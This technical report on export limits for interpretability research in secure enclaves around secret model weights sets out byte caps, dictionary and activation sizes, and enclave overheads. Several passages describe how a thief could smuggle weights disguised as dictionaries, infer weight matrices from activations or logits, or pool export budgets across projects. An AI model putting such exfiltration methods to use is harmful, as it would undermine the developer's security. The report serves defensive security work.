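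Within a layer, the team can often select features. Steering with a feature requires only its decoder direction, which is 14 kB for the example model. In one *Qwen-Scope* demonstration, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese. The researchers needed the whole dictionary to rank the active features and find one for Chinese text. They then suppressed that feature using only its direction, and the answer stayed in English.

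To also detect a feature, the user needs its encoder row and constant, which brings the total to 29 kB per feature. A thousand features take up 29 MB, which fits within the smallest budget.

Exporting individual rows works directly for dictionaries with a threshold for each feature. If a dictionary instead keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, whether a feature is active depends on the scores of all the others, which can't be computed from a single exported row. He et al. trained dictionaries of this second kind, then converted them to use a threshold so that each feature can be evaluated independently. A team planning a partial export could do the same conversion before leaving the enclave.

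Researchers can shrink a dictionary by removing "dead" features, which never activate. caiovicentino1's *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports that 24,956 of the dictionary's 40,960 features are alive, so removing the rest would make the file 39% smaller. *Qwen-Scope* reports almost no dead features in most of its dictionaries, so removing them would save little space there.

Published collections already contain partial versions. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* offers 64 full dictionaries along with lists of selected features and compact encoders.

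### Labels and examples

People outside the enclave can't produce new activations to run through a dictionary, so a full dictionary is useful to them mainly for analysing recorded activations that the team has also exported, or for comparing features with one another. They need labels and examples to learn what the features represent.

Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* includes two dictionaries for R1, an open model. It also includes databases of the examples that activate each feature most strongly, because R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run.

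Draye and colleagues' software produces such examples in one pass over a large text, for instance 10 million tokens, by keeping a running list of the passages in which each feature was most active. A language model can then write a short description of what these passages have in common.

Feature labels take up little space. One label on Neuronpedia, "references to database concepts and structures", is 46 bytes. At 50 bytes each, labels for 65,536 features take up 3.3 MB.

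Examples can be more than half as large as the dictionary. If the team exports 20 passages of 128 tokens for each feature, with the feature's activation at every token, the examples take up 15 kB per feature, assuming four bytes of text and two bytes of activation per token. The feature itself takes up 29 kB.

The team can export most of that text once instead of repeating it for each feature. The Neuronpedia page draws its examples from 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, which take up only 17 MB. For each example, the team needs four bytes to identify a token in this collection and two for the activation there. Twenty examples therefore take up 120 bytes per feature instead of 15 kB, but the reader loses the activations at the other tokens in each passage. If the collection is public, the team doesn't need to export the text at all.

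| What the team exports, with 65,536 features per layer | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 1.9 GB | 115 GB |
| Encoder only | 940 MB | 57 GB |
| 1,000 selected features per layer | 29 MB | 1.7 GB |
| Labels | 3.3 MB | 200 MB |
| 20 complete passages per feature | 1 GB | 61 GB |
| 20 references per feature, plus the text once | 25 MB | 500 MB |

Labels and references for all 4 million features total 700 MB, which fits within the middle of the three budgets. The dictionaries containing those features are more than ten times the size of the largest budget.

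Exporting labels without examples is risky because a language model may describe a feature wrongly. Google tests a label by giving it to a model with a shuffled set of passages and asking the model to pick out those that activate the feature. A team could run this test inside the enclave and export the score with each label, adding one or two bytes per feature. A reader who doubts a particular label would still need the examples.

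## Which research exceeds a cap set relative to model size?

Most kinds of research export fit within a 1% cap for the example model, but activations recorded at every token, long lists of likely next tokens for a million answers, and dictionaries for every layer exceed it.

The table compares estimated exports with the three illustrative budgets. "After trimming" means the export fits the budget once the team removes repeated text, compresses its text files, stores activations at 4 bits per number, halves an adapter's rank or keeps only the half of a dictionary that detects features. A trimmed export still covers every prompt, answer, layer and feature. The probe study is the one with 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each.

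| Export | Size | 1% (10 GB) | 0.1% (1 GB) | 0.01% (100 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong results for a million questions | 125 kB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Linear probes for all 61 layers | 1.75 MB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Research paper | 4 MB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Text of 5,000 answers | 10 MB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rank-16 adapter for the attention grids | 112 MB | Fits | Fits | After trimming |
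| Probe study, one row per prompt, one layer | 143 MB | Fits | Fits | After trimming |
| Dictionary of 65,536 features, one layer | 1.9 GB | Fits | After trimming | No |
| Text of a million answers | 2 GB | Fits | After trimming | No |
| Probe study, one row per prompt, all layers | 8.7 GB | Fits | No | No |
| Logs of 21,730 agent runs | 10 GB | Fits exactly | After trimming | No |
| Probe study, every token, one layer | 29 GB | After trimming | No | No |
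| The 20 likeliest tokens at each step, a million answers | 60 GB | No | No | No |
| Dictionaries of 65,536 features, all layers | 115 GB | No | No | No |
| Probe study, every token, all layers | 1.75 TB | No | No | No |
| One layer's activations for 8 billion tokens | 115 TB | No | No | No |
| All logits for a million answers | 160 TB | No | No | No |

Lowering the cap from 1% to 0.1% of model size rules out exporting one row per prompt at every layer, so the team would have to choose its layer before leaving the enclave. Lowering it to 0.01% also rules out exporting large collections of text, so nobody outside could check a million answers or a full set of agent logs.

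A modest study's exports are small even in total. For the lie-detector team, the paper, 5,000 answers, 61 probes and one row of activations per answer at the best layer add up to about 87 MB, which fits the smallest budget.

Some exports exceed the largest budget by much more than others. The lists of likely tokens are six times too large, but a team could cut them to 9 GB by keeping three tokens at each step instead of 20. The probe study's full recording is 175 times too large, and even at 4 bits per number, the team would have to leave out about 98% of it. Hardly anyone would ask to export the 115 TB of activations, which are raw material for training a dictionary.

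### The same percentages of a small model

As models get smaller, a budget set as a percentage of model size shrinks much faster than the amount of data researchers need to export. For example, a conventional model with the shape of Google's Gemma 2 9B has 9 billion weights, 42 layers and a width of 3,584. At one byte each, the weights take up 9 GB, so the three budgets are 90 MB, 9 MB and 900 kB.

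| Export | Share of the example model | Size for the 9 GB model | Share of the 9 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes for all layers | 0.0002% | 600 kB | 0.007% |
| Research paper | 0.0004% | 4 MB | 0.04% |
| Probe study, one row per prompt, one layer | 0.014% | 72 MB | 0.8% |
| Dictionary of 65,536 features, one layer | 0.19% | 940 MB | 10% |
| Text of a million answers | 0.2% | 2 GB | 22% |
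| Probe study, one row per prompt, all layers | 0.87% | 3 GB | 33% |
| Logs of 21,730 agent runs | 1% | 10 GB | 111% |
| Probe study, every token, one layer | 2.9% | 14 GB | 159% |

Only the first three exports fit the 1% budget. The smallest budget, 900 kB, would not hold an average research paper.

The small model's weights take up 111 times less space than the example model's, but a row of its activations is still half as long, and a million answers take up the same space whichever model wrote them. The 1% budget therefore holds about 12,600 tokens of activations from one layer, compared with 700,000 for the example model. If researchers export activations from every layer, the budget holds about 300 tokens, which is less than one 500-token answer.

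Stealing a small model usually does less harm than stealing a large one, because companies' most capable models tend to be large and anyone can already download good models with 9 billion weights. A proportional cap therefore often allows the fewest bytes for the models whose theft would matter least. But a small model trained specially on biology could be dangerous, and a cheap model with millions of customers is valuable to its owner.

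The first enclave pilots used small models, so research could exceed a relative cap early on. A cap of 1% of model size would allow 2.5 MB of exports for the 250 MB version of GPT-2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it would allow 800 MB if the model filled all 80 GB of the chip it ran on.

Operators still have a good reason to scale the budget with the model. With a 1% budget, a thief needs 100 full budgets to remove a model of any size, but a flat allowance of 10 GB would let a single project take out the entire 9 GB model. A fixed percentage gives every model the same protection, but an operator could choose a higher percentage for models whose loss would do little harm. At 10%, the 9 GB model would have a budget of 900 MB, enough for the compressed text of a million answers.

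### How many projects need the large exports?

Nobody appears to have counted how many projects would need to export activations or dictionaries from an enclave. The closest evidence comes from studies of the access that researchers need.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 safety papers by subject, recorded how the researchers behind each one accessed the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers. In the table, an API is a programming interface that lets outside software send prompts to a company's model and receive its answers.

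| Research area | Papers | Model built by the authors' organisation | API | Openly available model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Most evaluation papers needed only the model's answers, which amount to little data. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers involved training a model further. The retrained model would have to stay inside an enclave, but researchers could export a small adapter. Interpretability papers, which made up 38% of all the papers, would account for most of the large exports.

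That figure probably overstates the share of projects that would exceed a 1% budget. Many interpretability studies need few activations, or need them only while the analysis runs. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activation values. Their sample also leans towards interpretability, because they started with safety papers from five companies and took every paper from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture.

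In other ways the study probably understates demand. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that access was a major factor in which projects they took on, and abandoned projects leave no papers to count. The sample also dates from April 2023. One interviewee said then that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. By 2026, Goodfire and Brauer et al. had each recorded activations from trillion-parameter models.

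Outside evaluators can rarely make such recordings on a secret model. Charnock and colleagues label black-box, grey-box and white-box access as levels 1 to 3 and match them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access. Level 2 includes log-probabilities and further training of the model but no activations, although grey-box access can include some. Only level 3 gives full access to activations. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

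An evaluator at level 1 could therefore exceed a 1% budget only by exporting an enormous amount of text. At level 2, an evaluator could exceed it by exporting lists of likely tokens or a retrained copy of the model. A proportional cap would constrain very little of outsiders' current work on closed models. It would start to matter as companies granted level 3 access, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for models that show large jumps in capability and whose release depends on the evaluation.

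Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) look at the same access from the company's side in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. They rated the risk of model theft as medium for access to the model's answers and high for reading its internals.

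Hurel and colleagues put reading activations and reading weights in one category, so the high rating doesn't settle how to treat a file of activations. The theft risks they list for that category are the removal of weights and the loss of the model's design. Someone who can read the weights can obviously steal them, but we can infer little from that about someone who can read only activations.

None of these studies gives a figure in its main text for the amount of data researchers would export. Hurel and colleagues come closest to the subject. They recommend that evaluators ask for no more access than they need and that companies make it technically difficult to extract anything else. They also warn that someone with long-term access can accumulate information. Their list of controls includes "no-export environments", but if an environment let nothing out at all, even an accuracy figure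 would have to stay inside.

### Should a dictionary count as much as the weights?

Under a proportional cap, a gigabyte of dictionary counts the same as a gigabyte of weights. Researchers can reasonably object that a dictionary is not a copy of the model. Someone who stole all 115 GB of dictionaries for the example model could not use them to run it. The same is true of recorded activations, even if they take up more space than the model.

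The objection is mostly right about truthfully labeled files. The clearest exceptions are transcoders, some of whose features closely match single neurons in the original model, and sets of full logits large enough to reveal the model's final weight matrix. But the cap exists for files that may be falsely labeled. Dictionaries, recordings and weights are all long lists of numbers, so a file labeled as a dictionary could contain weights.

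Greenblatt's upload limits for Redwood Research were attractive mainly because they could work even against an attacker who controlled the servers. They lose that benefit if the operator has to trust someone's description of each file.

If the operator counts one type of file at less than its full size, anyone who can pass off weights as that type can export more of them. Suppose dictionaries count toward the cap at a tenth of their size. An honest team could then export 100 GB of dictionaries under a 10 GB cap, nearly enough to cover every layer. But a thief could also export 100 GB of weights labelled as a dictionary, and would need ten projects instead of 100 to remove the example model.

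How much this matters depends on the threat. If the operator is worried about a careless or mildly dishonest visitor, checks on the enclave's own machines may be enough to tell a dictionary from stolen weights. If it is worried about a state that has already broken into those machines, it can't rely on those checks and has to count every exported byte toward the cap.

Defenders of the cap also argue that rich exports can reveal trade secrets or help someone imitate the model. *Threat Model*, the part of the SL5 draft that lists what a company must protect, includes model outputs for this reason. Bucknall and Trager go further, writing that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty". They don't cite an experiment for this, but Charnock and colleagues give a similar warning and cite earlier research.

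A byte cap protects well against someone reconstructing all or nearly all of the weights. A 10 GB export can't carry more than 10 GB of information about the weights, even if it contains activations and someone uses the best possible method to infer weights from them. If a thief would be satisfied with the example model at 4 bits per weight, or 500 GB, then 10 GB is at most 2% of what the thief needs.

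Byte caps protect much less against imitation. A competitor can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them, a process called distillation. The 1% budget for the example model has room for 5 million answers of 500 tokens each. The competitor may not need an enclave, since paying customers receive answers too. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large numbers of automated queries.

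Caps do even less to protect trade secrets, which can be very short. The width of the example model, for instance, is a four-digit number, and any cap that allows a paper to be exported would allow that number out too. Bucknall and Trager note that even knowing how large a model is might encourage others to build one of the same size or larger.

The risk of imitation and the loss of secrets are therefore reasons to inspect the contents of an export, which a byte cap is meant to make unnecessary. They do not justify counting each gigabyte of a dictionary against a cap. A million answers from the example model take up about as much space as one dictionary for one layer, but a competitor who wanted to copy the model's behaviour would almost certainly prefer the answers.

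The cap could also tighten for reasons unrelated to research. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a later post that builds on Greenblatt's, argues that text is inherently more compressible than weights, so an operator can compress its outgoing text and then lower the limit. That works well for a company whose traffic is mostly text. It would hurt teams that export activations, because ordinary compression shrinks activations much less than text and so would offset little of the reduction.

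### Other ways to set the limit

Thiergart and colleagues accept that an organisation needs other controls when the outputs it requires are not much smaller than the model. For research, an operator could replace the percentage cap with a fixed number of bytes, set separate limits for different file types, or keep a low standard limit and review requests to exceed it.

**A fixed limit** is the easiest to plan around. A team would know before applying whether its export fits, even if the company keeps the model's size secret, as many do. Compressing the weights or adding experts to the model would not change the allowance. But a limit that suits large models leaves small ones unprotected. The table compares four possible rules, with limits chosen for illustration.

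| Rule for each project | Budget for the 9 GB model | Full budgets needed to remove it | Budget for the 1 TB model | Full budgets needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the weights | 90 MB | 100 | 10 GB | 100 |
| 10 GB for every model | 10 GB | 1 | 10 GB | 100 |
| 1 GB for every model | 1 GB | 9 | 1 GB | 1,000 |
| 1% or 1 GB, whichever is larger | 1 GB | 9 | 10 GB | 100 |

The 1 GB minimum in the last rule avoids most of the problems with small models. One gigabyte can hold a paper, the probe study's single-layer recording and the compressed text of a million answers together, or one dictionary of 65,536 features with a little space left. Nine dishonest projects could together export the whole 9 GB model, which may be acceptable if similar models are free to download. If a small model is dangerous, the operator should drop the minimum.

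**Separate limits for each type of file** deal better with imitation and trade secrets. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that can lead to an internet standard), takes this approach. It defines a class called Sensitive Model Information, which has stricter release rules than ordinary answers. Depending on the system, the class may include weights, logits, log-probabilities, activations and reasoning traces.

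An enclave operator might let researchers export 4 GB of text, 4 GB of trained tools, 1.9 GB of activations and 100 MB of full logits. The logits limit would cover about 310 tokens from the example model, far fewer than the roughly 7,168 needed to reconstruct its final weight matrix.

These limits add up to 10 GB, so the operator doesn't have to sort files correctly to prevent theft. A thief who disguised weights as each permitted type would still get out no more than 1% of the model. Mislabelling would undermine only the rules about content, such as the limit on logits. However, a team that wanted to export only activations could take just 1.9 GB, even though 10 GB of activations would pose no greater risk of theft than 10 GB of mixed files. The operator could let teams move unused allowance from text to activations, as long as the total and the limit on logits stayed the same.

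**Reviewed exceptions** suit the rare project that needs to export one very large file. The operator sets a low standard limit, and a team that needs more explains why. Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the company's own research decide case by case which outside projects get access, with more sensitive access going to researchers who have earned more trust. The same board could decide on large exports.

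Nobody can read 115 GB of numbers, so even with a human reviewer the decision would rest partly on automatic tests. The operator could rerun a random sample of the team's prompts and compare the activations with those in the file. It could also apply a dictionary to new text and measure how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations. These tests should run on a machine that the team and any intruder are unlikely to control. They would expose a file that is plainly not what the team says it is, but they can't prove that a file contains nothing extra.

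The operator should therefore count exceptions towards its total for all projects. A set of dictionaries for all 61 layers of the example model is 11.5% of the size of the weights, so nine such exceptions would let out more data than the weights contain. A thief who controlled every approved project would need nine years to steal the model if the operator approved one exception a year, or nine months if it approved one a month.

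Some exports, such as the probe study's full 1.75 TB recording, are too large even for this. Approving that recording would let out a file large enough to hold the entire model. For sensitive information, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests having part of the outside team examine the material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. That approach could work here, so the recording would not have to leave the company.

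## How much export can be avoided by running the analysis inside?

Running the analysis inside the enclave avoids nearly all of the export from probe studies and from experiments that change activations. For the probe study with 10,000 prompts, the export falls from 1.75 TB to about 7 MB. The reduction is smaller when the finished product is large, such as a set of dictionaries for every layer.

### Sending the experiment to the model

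To run an experiment inside, the researcher has to describe it in a form that the operator's machines can check and carry out. NNsight and NDIF use a graph of operations, in which arrows show which operations use the results of others. The graph connects to the model through what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call getters and setters. A getter copies a value from the model's computation into the experiment, and a setter puts a value from the experiment back into the model. Nothing runs until the graph is complete, and the researcher receives only the values marked for saving.

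Activation patching, a standard way to find out which activations carry a piece of information, shows how this works. Take two sentences that differ in one name:

- When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to
- When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to

A good model continues the first with "Anna" and the second with "Tom". The researcher wants to know where the model keeps track of who is giving the drink. The experiment has four steps:

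1. Run the first sentence and use a getter to copy the activations at one layer, say layer 20, for the second "Tom".
2. Run the second sentence and use a setter to put those activations in place of the ones for the second "Anna".
3. Let the model finish, and subtract its logit for "Tom" from its logit for "Anna".
4. Save that one number.

Without the patch, the number for the second sentence should be negative, since the model gives "Tom" a higher probability. If the patch makes it positive, the copied row carried enough information about the giver to change the answer. The researcher then repeats the test at other layers and words to map where the information is at each stage.

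All the activations in this experiment stay on the server. With 15 tokens per sentence, testing every position at all 61 layers of the example model takes 915 patches per pair of sentences. At one number per patch, 32 pairs produce 29,280 numbers, or 117 kB at four bytes each.

### The comparison with Petals

Petals, an older system for sharing large models, runs the researcher's part of the experiment on the researcher's own computer. Volunteers' machines each run some of the model's layers. To patch an activation, the researcher receives the activations at the chosen layer, changes them locally and sends them back.

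Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of both systems on a server with one graphics processor, connected to the user by a link of about 60 MB per second. They used batches of 32 examples from a dataset of sentences like the ones above. When they only ran the model, the two systems took about the same time. To make that comparison fair, they had NDIF return the final layer's activations, as Petals does, although it could have returned just the predicted token. When they patched activations, NDIF was clearly faster, because it computed the difference in logits on the server and returned only that.

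The number of bytes each system sent was not reported, but it is easy to estimate for the example model. One layer's activations for 32 sentences of 15 tokens take up 6.9 MB. A single patch in the Petals style sends out three such sets (one from each version of the sentences and one from the final layer) and takes one back in, for a total of 21 MB out and 7 MB in. This transfer would take nearly half a second on a 60 MB/s link. The same patch on NDIF returns 32 numbers, or 128 bytes.

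A Petals user could export much less by keeping each layer's activations after the first download and taking only the last token's final row from each patched run. Running the full set of patches would still export about 1.3 GB, roughly 11,000 times as much as the 117 kB of results. That would exceed the 0.1% budget, while the results alone are hundreds of times smaller than the smallest budget.

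Petals would be unsuitable for a secret model in any case, because the user's computer needs the model's last weight matrix to turn the final activations into token probabilities.

NDIF blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only operations on an approved list. These rules are meant mainly to stop researchers who share a model from interfering with one another, and they alone would not stop a thief. Someone who can read the numbers entering and leaving a grid of weights can calculate the weights with ordinary algebra, given enough varied tokens, and could do so inside the experiment. One of Kimi's expert grids has about 15 million weights, which would fit in the smallest budget at one byte each. So an operator would still need to limit the total bytes returned, even if every experiment used only approved operations.

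### Proposals for secret models

NDIF serves only open models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could use the same approach for secret models. One practical obstacle is that NNsight code refers to parts of the model by name, such as the sixteenth layer of Llama 3.1, so the researcher has to know the model's design. Trask and colleagues, who ran the double-blind pilots, say that a next step for their own system is a version that hides the model's design.

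The most developed proposal comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes its architecture, in which an auditor's tests run on a company's model inside an encrypted environment. The auditor could record activations, steer the model, see which experts each token passes through, and measure how the output responds to changes in the input. Separate controls would restrict and monitor what leaves the environment.

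*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes the same kind of design. A standard interface would give evaluators useful signals from inside the model without revealing its weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" would limit how much anyone could extract. According to the abstract, the encrypted hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

Neither account quantifies the export limit. Raw activations would soon fill even a 1% budget, but hardly any study would come near a limit if the interface returned finished measurements instead.

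OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event held with Pour Demain in Brussels, includes a proposal for a European pilot.

### How much slower is an encrypted enclave?

Pour Demain has tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using a machine with eight NVIDIA H200 processors. It recorded activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that encryption made the recording 33% to 38% slower. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells the service, so they have an interest in presenting the slowdown as fixable, but their measurements support that explanation.

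A model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which receive instructions from an ordinary processor (CPU). Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the software records them once and then replays them with a single command per token. But vllm-lens copies out activations using small pieces of Python code attached to the layers, and that code doesn't run during a replay. So the tool switches replay off, and the CPU has to send each instruction separately.

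Encryption slows each of these messages. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), also from Tinfoil, reports that the GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, but anything that passes between the CPU and GPU has to go through an encrypted staging area. Issuing one instruction took about twice as long on H200-generation chips and 3.5 times as long on the newer Blackwell chips.

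To separate the effects, the Tinfoil team also timed the software with replay switched off but without vllm-lens:

| How the model ran | Without encryption | With encryption | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Without replay, no tool attached | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Without replay, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Switching off replay accounts for most of the slowdown from encryption, and vllm-lens itself adds at most a few percentage points. The timings seem to come from a second model that McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. For GLM-5.1, they report a slowdown of 6.7% with replay and 33.4% with vllm-lens, so the 38% in their headline range is probably for the unnamed model.

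The percentages do not include a larger slowdown from running without replay. Even with no encryption, this took 3.5 times as long as running with replay. Recording activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as normal unencrypted running, and encryption accounted for the smaller part of the difference. A team studying one layer could avoid most of this slowdown if the tool switched off replay only for that layer. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest this change but have not made it.

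OpenMined advertises an overhead of 5–7% on a model of the same size. That matches the GLM-5.1 figure for ordinary running, but the overhead is higher for a team that records activations with the current tool.

In other tests, the loss during ordinary running varies widely with the hardware and software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, so they too have an interest in low figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two smaller models on a single chip.

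This kind of encryption is needed only if the researchers want to hide their tests from the company, or if neither side trusts whoever runs the machines. A company that lets outsiders send experiments to its servers, as NDIF does, can keep the activations inside without such encryption.

### Probes and dictionaries trained inside

For the probe study, the team would record activations from all 61 layers inside the enclave, train a probe on each layer's activations, and delete the recording. About 7 MB of results would be worth exporting. The 61 probes take up 1.75 MB. Every probe's scores on the 10,000 prompts add 1.2 MB, so that others can recalculate the accuracy and see which prompts each probe got wrong. The best probe's scores for every token add 4 MB, so that readers can find the word at which the score rose. The prompts came from outside, so they don't have to be exported.

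If the team had run the analysis outside, it could have kept only one row per prompt within the 1% budget without compression. Running it inside lets the team compare every layer and every token, then export the results within the 0.01% budget.

Training dictionaries inside the environment helps just as much, but the finished dictionaries may still be too large to export. Training one on a single layer's activations over 8 billion tokens uses 115 TB of data, none of which has to leave. The finished dictionaries, with 65,536 features per layer as before, are the same size wherever the team trains them.

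The team can export less by taking out only what it learned. For one layer, this comes to about 57 MB: labels for every feature, references to examples, the 17 MB of text they refer to, and 1,000 complete features. The same selection for all 61 layers takes up 2.4 GB, less than 61 times as much, because the layers share the same text and it only has to be exported once.

| Study | Exported if the analysis runs outside | Exported if it runs inside | Smallest budget that holds the inside version |
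|---|---|---|---|
| Patching at every layer, 32 pairs of sentences | 1.3 GB | 117 kB | 0.01% |
| Probe study, every token, all layers | 1.75 TB | 7 MB | 0.01% |
| Dictionary for one layer, labels and selected features | 115 TB | 57 MB | 0.01% |
| Dictionary for one layer, complete | 115 TB | 1.9 GB | 1% |
| Dictionaries for all layers, labels and selected features | 7 PB | 2.4 GB | 1% |
| Dictionaries for all layers, complete | 7 PB | 115 GB | None |

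These are estimates for the example model, and the outside column assumes uncompressed 16-bit activations. The SL5 draft similarly advises operators to process outputs before transferring them.

A dictionary that stays inside can also shrink later exports. Suppose it keeps the 100 strongest features for each token. Identifying one of 65,536 features takes two bytes and recording its strength takes two more, so each token takes 400 bytes instead of 14,336. The probe study's 2 million tokens at one layer would then take 800 MB instead of 29 GB, which would fit the 0.1% budget. The recipients would lose whatever the dictionary failed to capture, possibly including the property they wanted to study.

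### Storage and computing

The operator has to provide the disks and processors that the researchers would otherwise use elsewhere. Storage for a probe study is a minor expense, but 20 teams that each keep 115 TB for dictionaries would need 2.3 PB. Training on activations as the model produces them would avoid most of that storage.

Recording takes negligible processor time for probes but considerable time for dictionaries. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens a second on one machine, recording takes under two and a half minutes for the probe study and nearly a week for the dictionary's 8 billion tokens. If the enclave ran five times more slowly, the probe recording would take 12 minutes and the dictionary recording about a month. The real slowdown should be smaller, because recording existing text processes many tokens with each instruction, whereas generating text adds one token at a time.

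Training inside an encrypted machine also takes longer. Verma and Drean found that training speed fell by 18–21% when they retrained whole models and by 30–32% when they trained small adapters. Adapter training slowed more because it involves less arithmetic but nearly as many messages between processors. A 32% drop in speed makes a job take 47% longer. Nobody timed the training of a probe or a dictionary in these tests, but a probe trains so quickly that the slowdown hardly matters.

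Sharing one loaded model among many teams is the main way to keep costs down. Models on NDIF are already in memory when a request arrives. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, sending an experiment there was faster than running it on a dedicated computing node for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Sharing a model this way limits researchers to approved operations. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, allows any code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

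### Slower exploration and approved code

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen the data. If they have a recording on their own machines, they can plot it, notice something odd and try another idea within minutes. In an enclave, each new idea may require permission both to run code and to export the result.

Most of that delay comes from people. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review, not computing, as the main bottleneck in double-blind evaluation. If each approval takes one working day, a team with a week inside can try about five ideas, one after another. It could try hundreds if the operator let approved operations run automatically.

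A team can work around slow reviews by requesting many analyses at once, since their results are small. Training probes on all 61 layers needs no more review than training a probe on one layer. The team can also try its analyses on an open model first to catch simple mistakes. NNsight can check on the researcher's own computer that an experiment's tensor shapes and data types are compatible, although this check would reveal the width of a secret model.

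It would be better for the operator to review the list of permitted operations once, run any experiment built from them, and limit the number of bytes returned. Researchers could then experiment inside the environment without waiting for approval, and human reviewers would check only unusually large or sensitive exports. This would not suit every study, because a new method may need an operation that nobody has approved.

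Approval also gives the company some control over the research. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), each party in the 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute could approve or deny every computation. This protects the model and the test questions, but it would also let a company refuse an experiment because the result might be embarrassing and claim the reason was security. A fixed list of permitted operations makes this harder, because the company has to agree to the list before it knows what the researchers will ask.

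### Can anyone else check the results?

A reader of the paper needs to know that the stated program ran on the stated model. Encrypted hardware can provide evidence of this through attestation, a signed record of the software the machine loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave run an agreed test and publish the signed result in a registry, so that people without the weights can verify what ran.

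The evidence has gaps. The enclave's operating system in the double-blind pilots was open source and had published reference values, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy to compare, because each build includes private signing keys.

Even a perfect record of the analysis would leave scientific mistakes undetected. Suppose the lie-detector team told the model "answer dishonestly" in half its prompts. The probe might have learned to recognise that instruction. It would then score very well in the enclave but fail on a model that lies without being told to. Attestation would confirm that the probe got its score, but not reveal that the score was misleading. Someone would have to run the probe on new prompts to find the mistake, and that requires the model.

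Small extra exports allow some checks without the whole recording. With one row of activations per prompt at the best layer for 1,000 of the prompts, which takes up 14 MB, an outsider could recompute those scores and try a different kind of probe. A team can also export a statistical summary of the whole recording. Fitting a linear probe by least squares requires only the sums of the activations and the sums of their products with each other and with the labels. For one layer, these sums come to about 26 million numbers, or 103 MB at four bytes each. An outsider could use them to refit the probe under different settings, but not to test it on a new kind of lie.

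A lasting enclave would let later teams rerun the work. For teams that can get access, this is better than an exported recording, which contains only the prompts the first team chose and doesn't let anyone patch an activation to see what the model would have done. Inside the enclave, a second team could write new prompts for the lie detector and find the problem in an afternoon.

Rerunning the work would also be easy, because NNsight's graphs can be saved and sent again. A second team could start from the same experiment and change one part. The enclave would have to keep the graph, the prompts, the software and the 1 TB of weights, but it could delete the 1.75 TB recording and regenerate it in a few minutes on request. The model wouldn't have to stay loaded between visits.

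The later team's access is much less certain. The company may withdraw the model, stop paying to keep old versions available, or refuse access to a critic. A team that reruns an experiment with the same code will also repeat any mistakes in it, so a useful check requires permission to change the experiment. Companies have also built little of the infrastructure for such checks so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

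A company that wants outsiders to rely on results from its enclave could promise, before the first study, to keep the model available for a set number of years and to let an independent body decide who may repeat the work. Without such a promise, a team has good reason to use some of its export budget on the sample of activations and the statistical summary, because it may be unable to take them out later.
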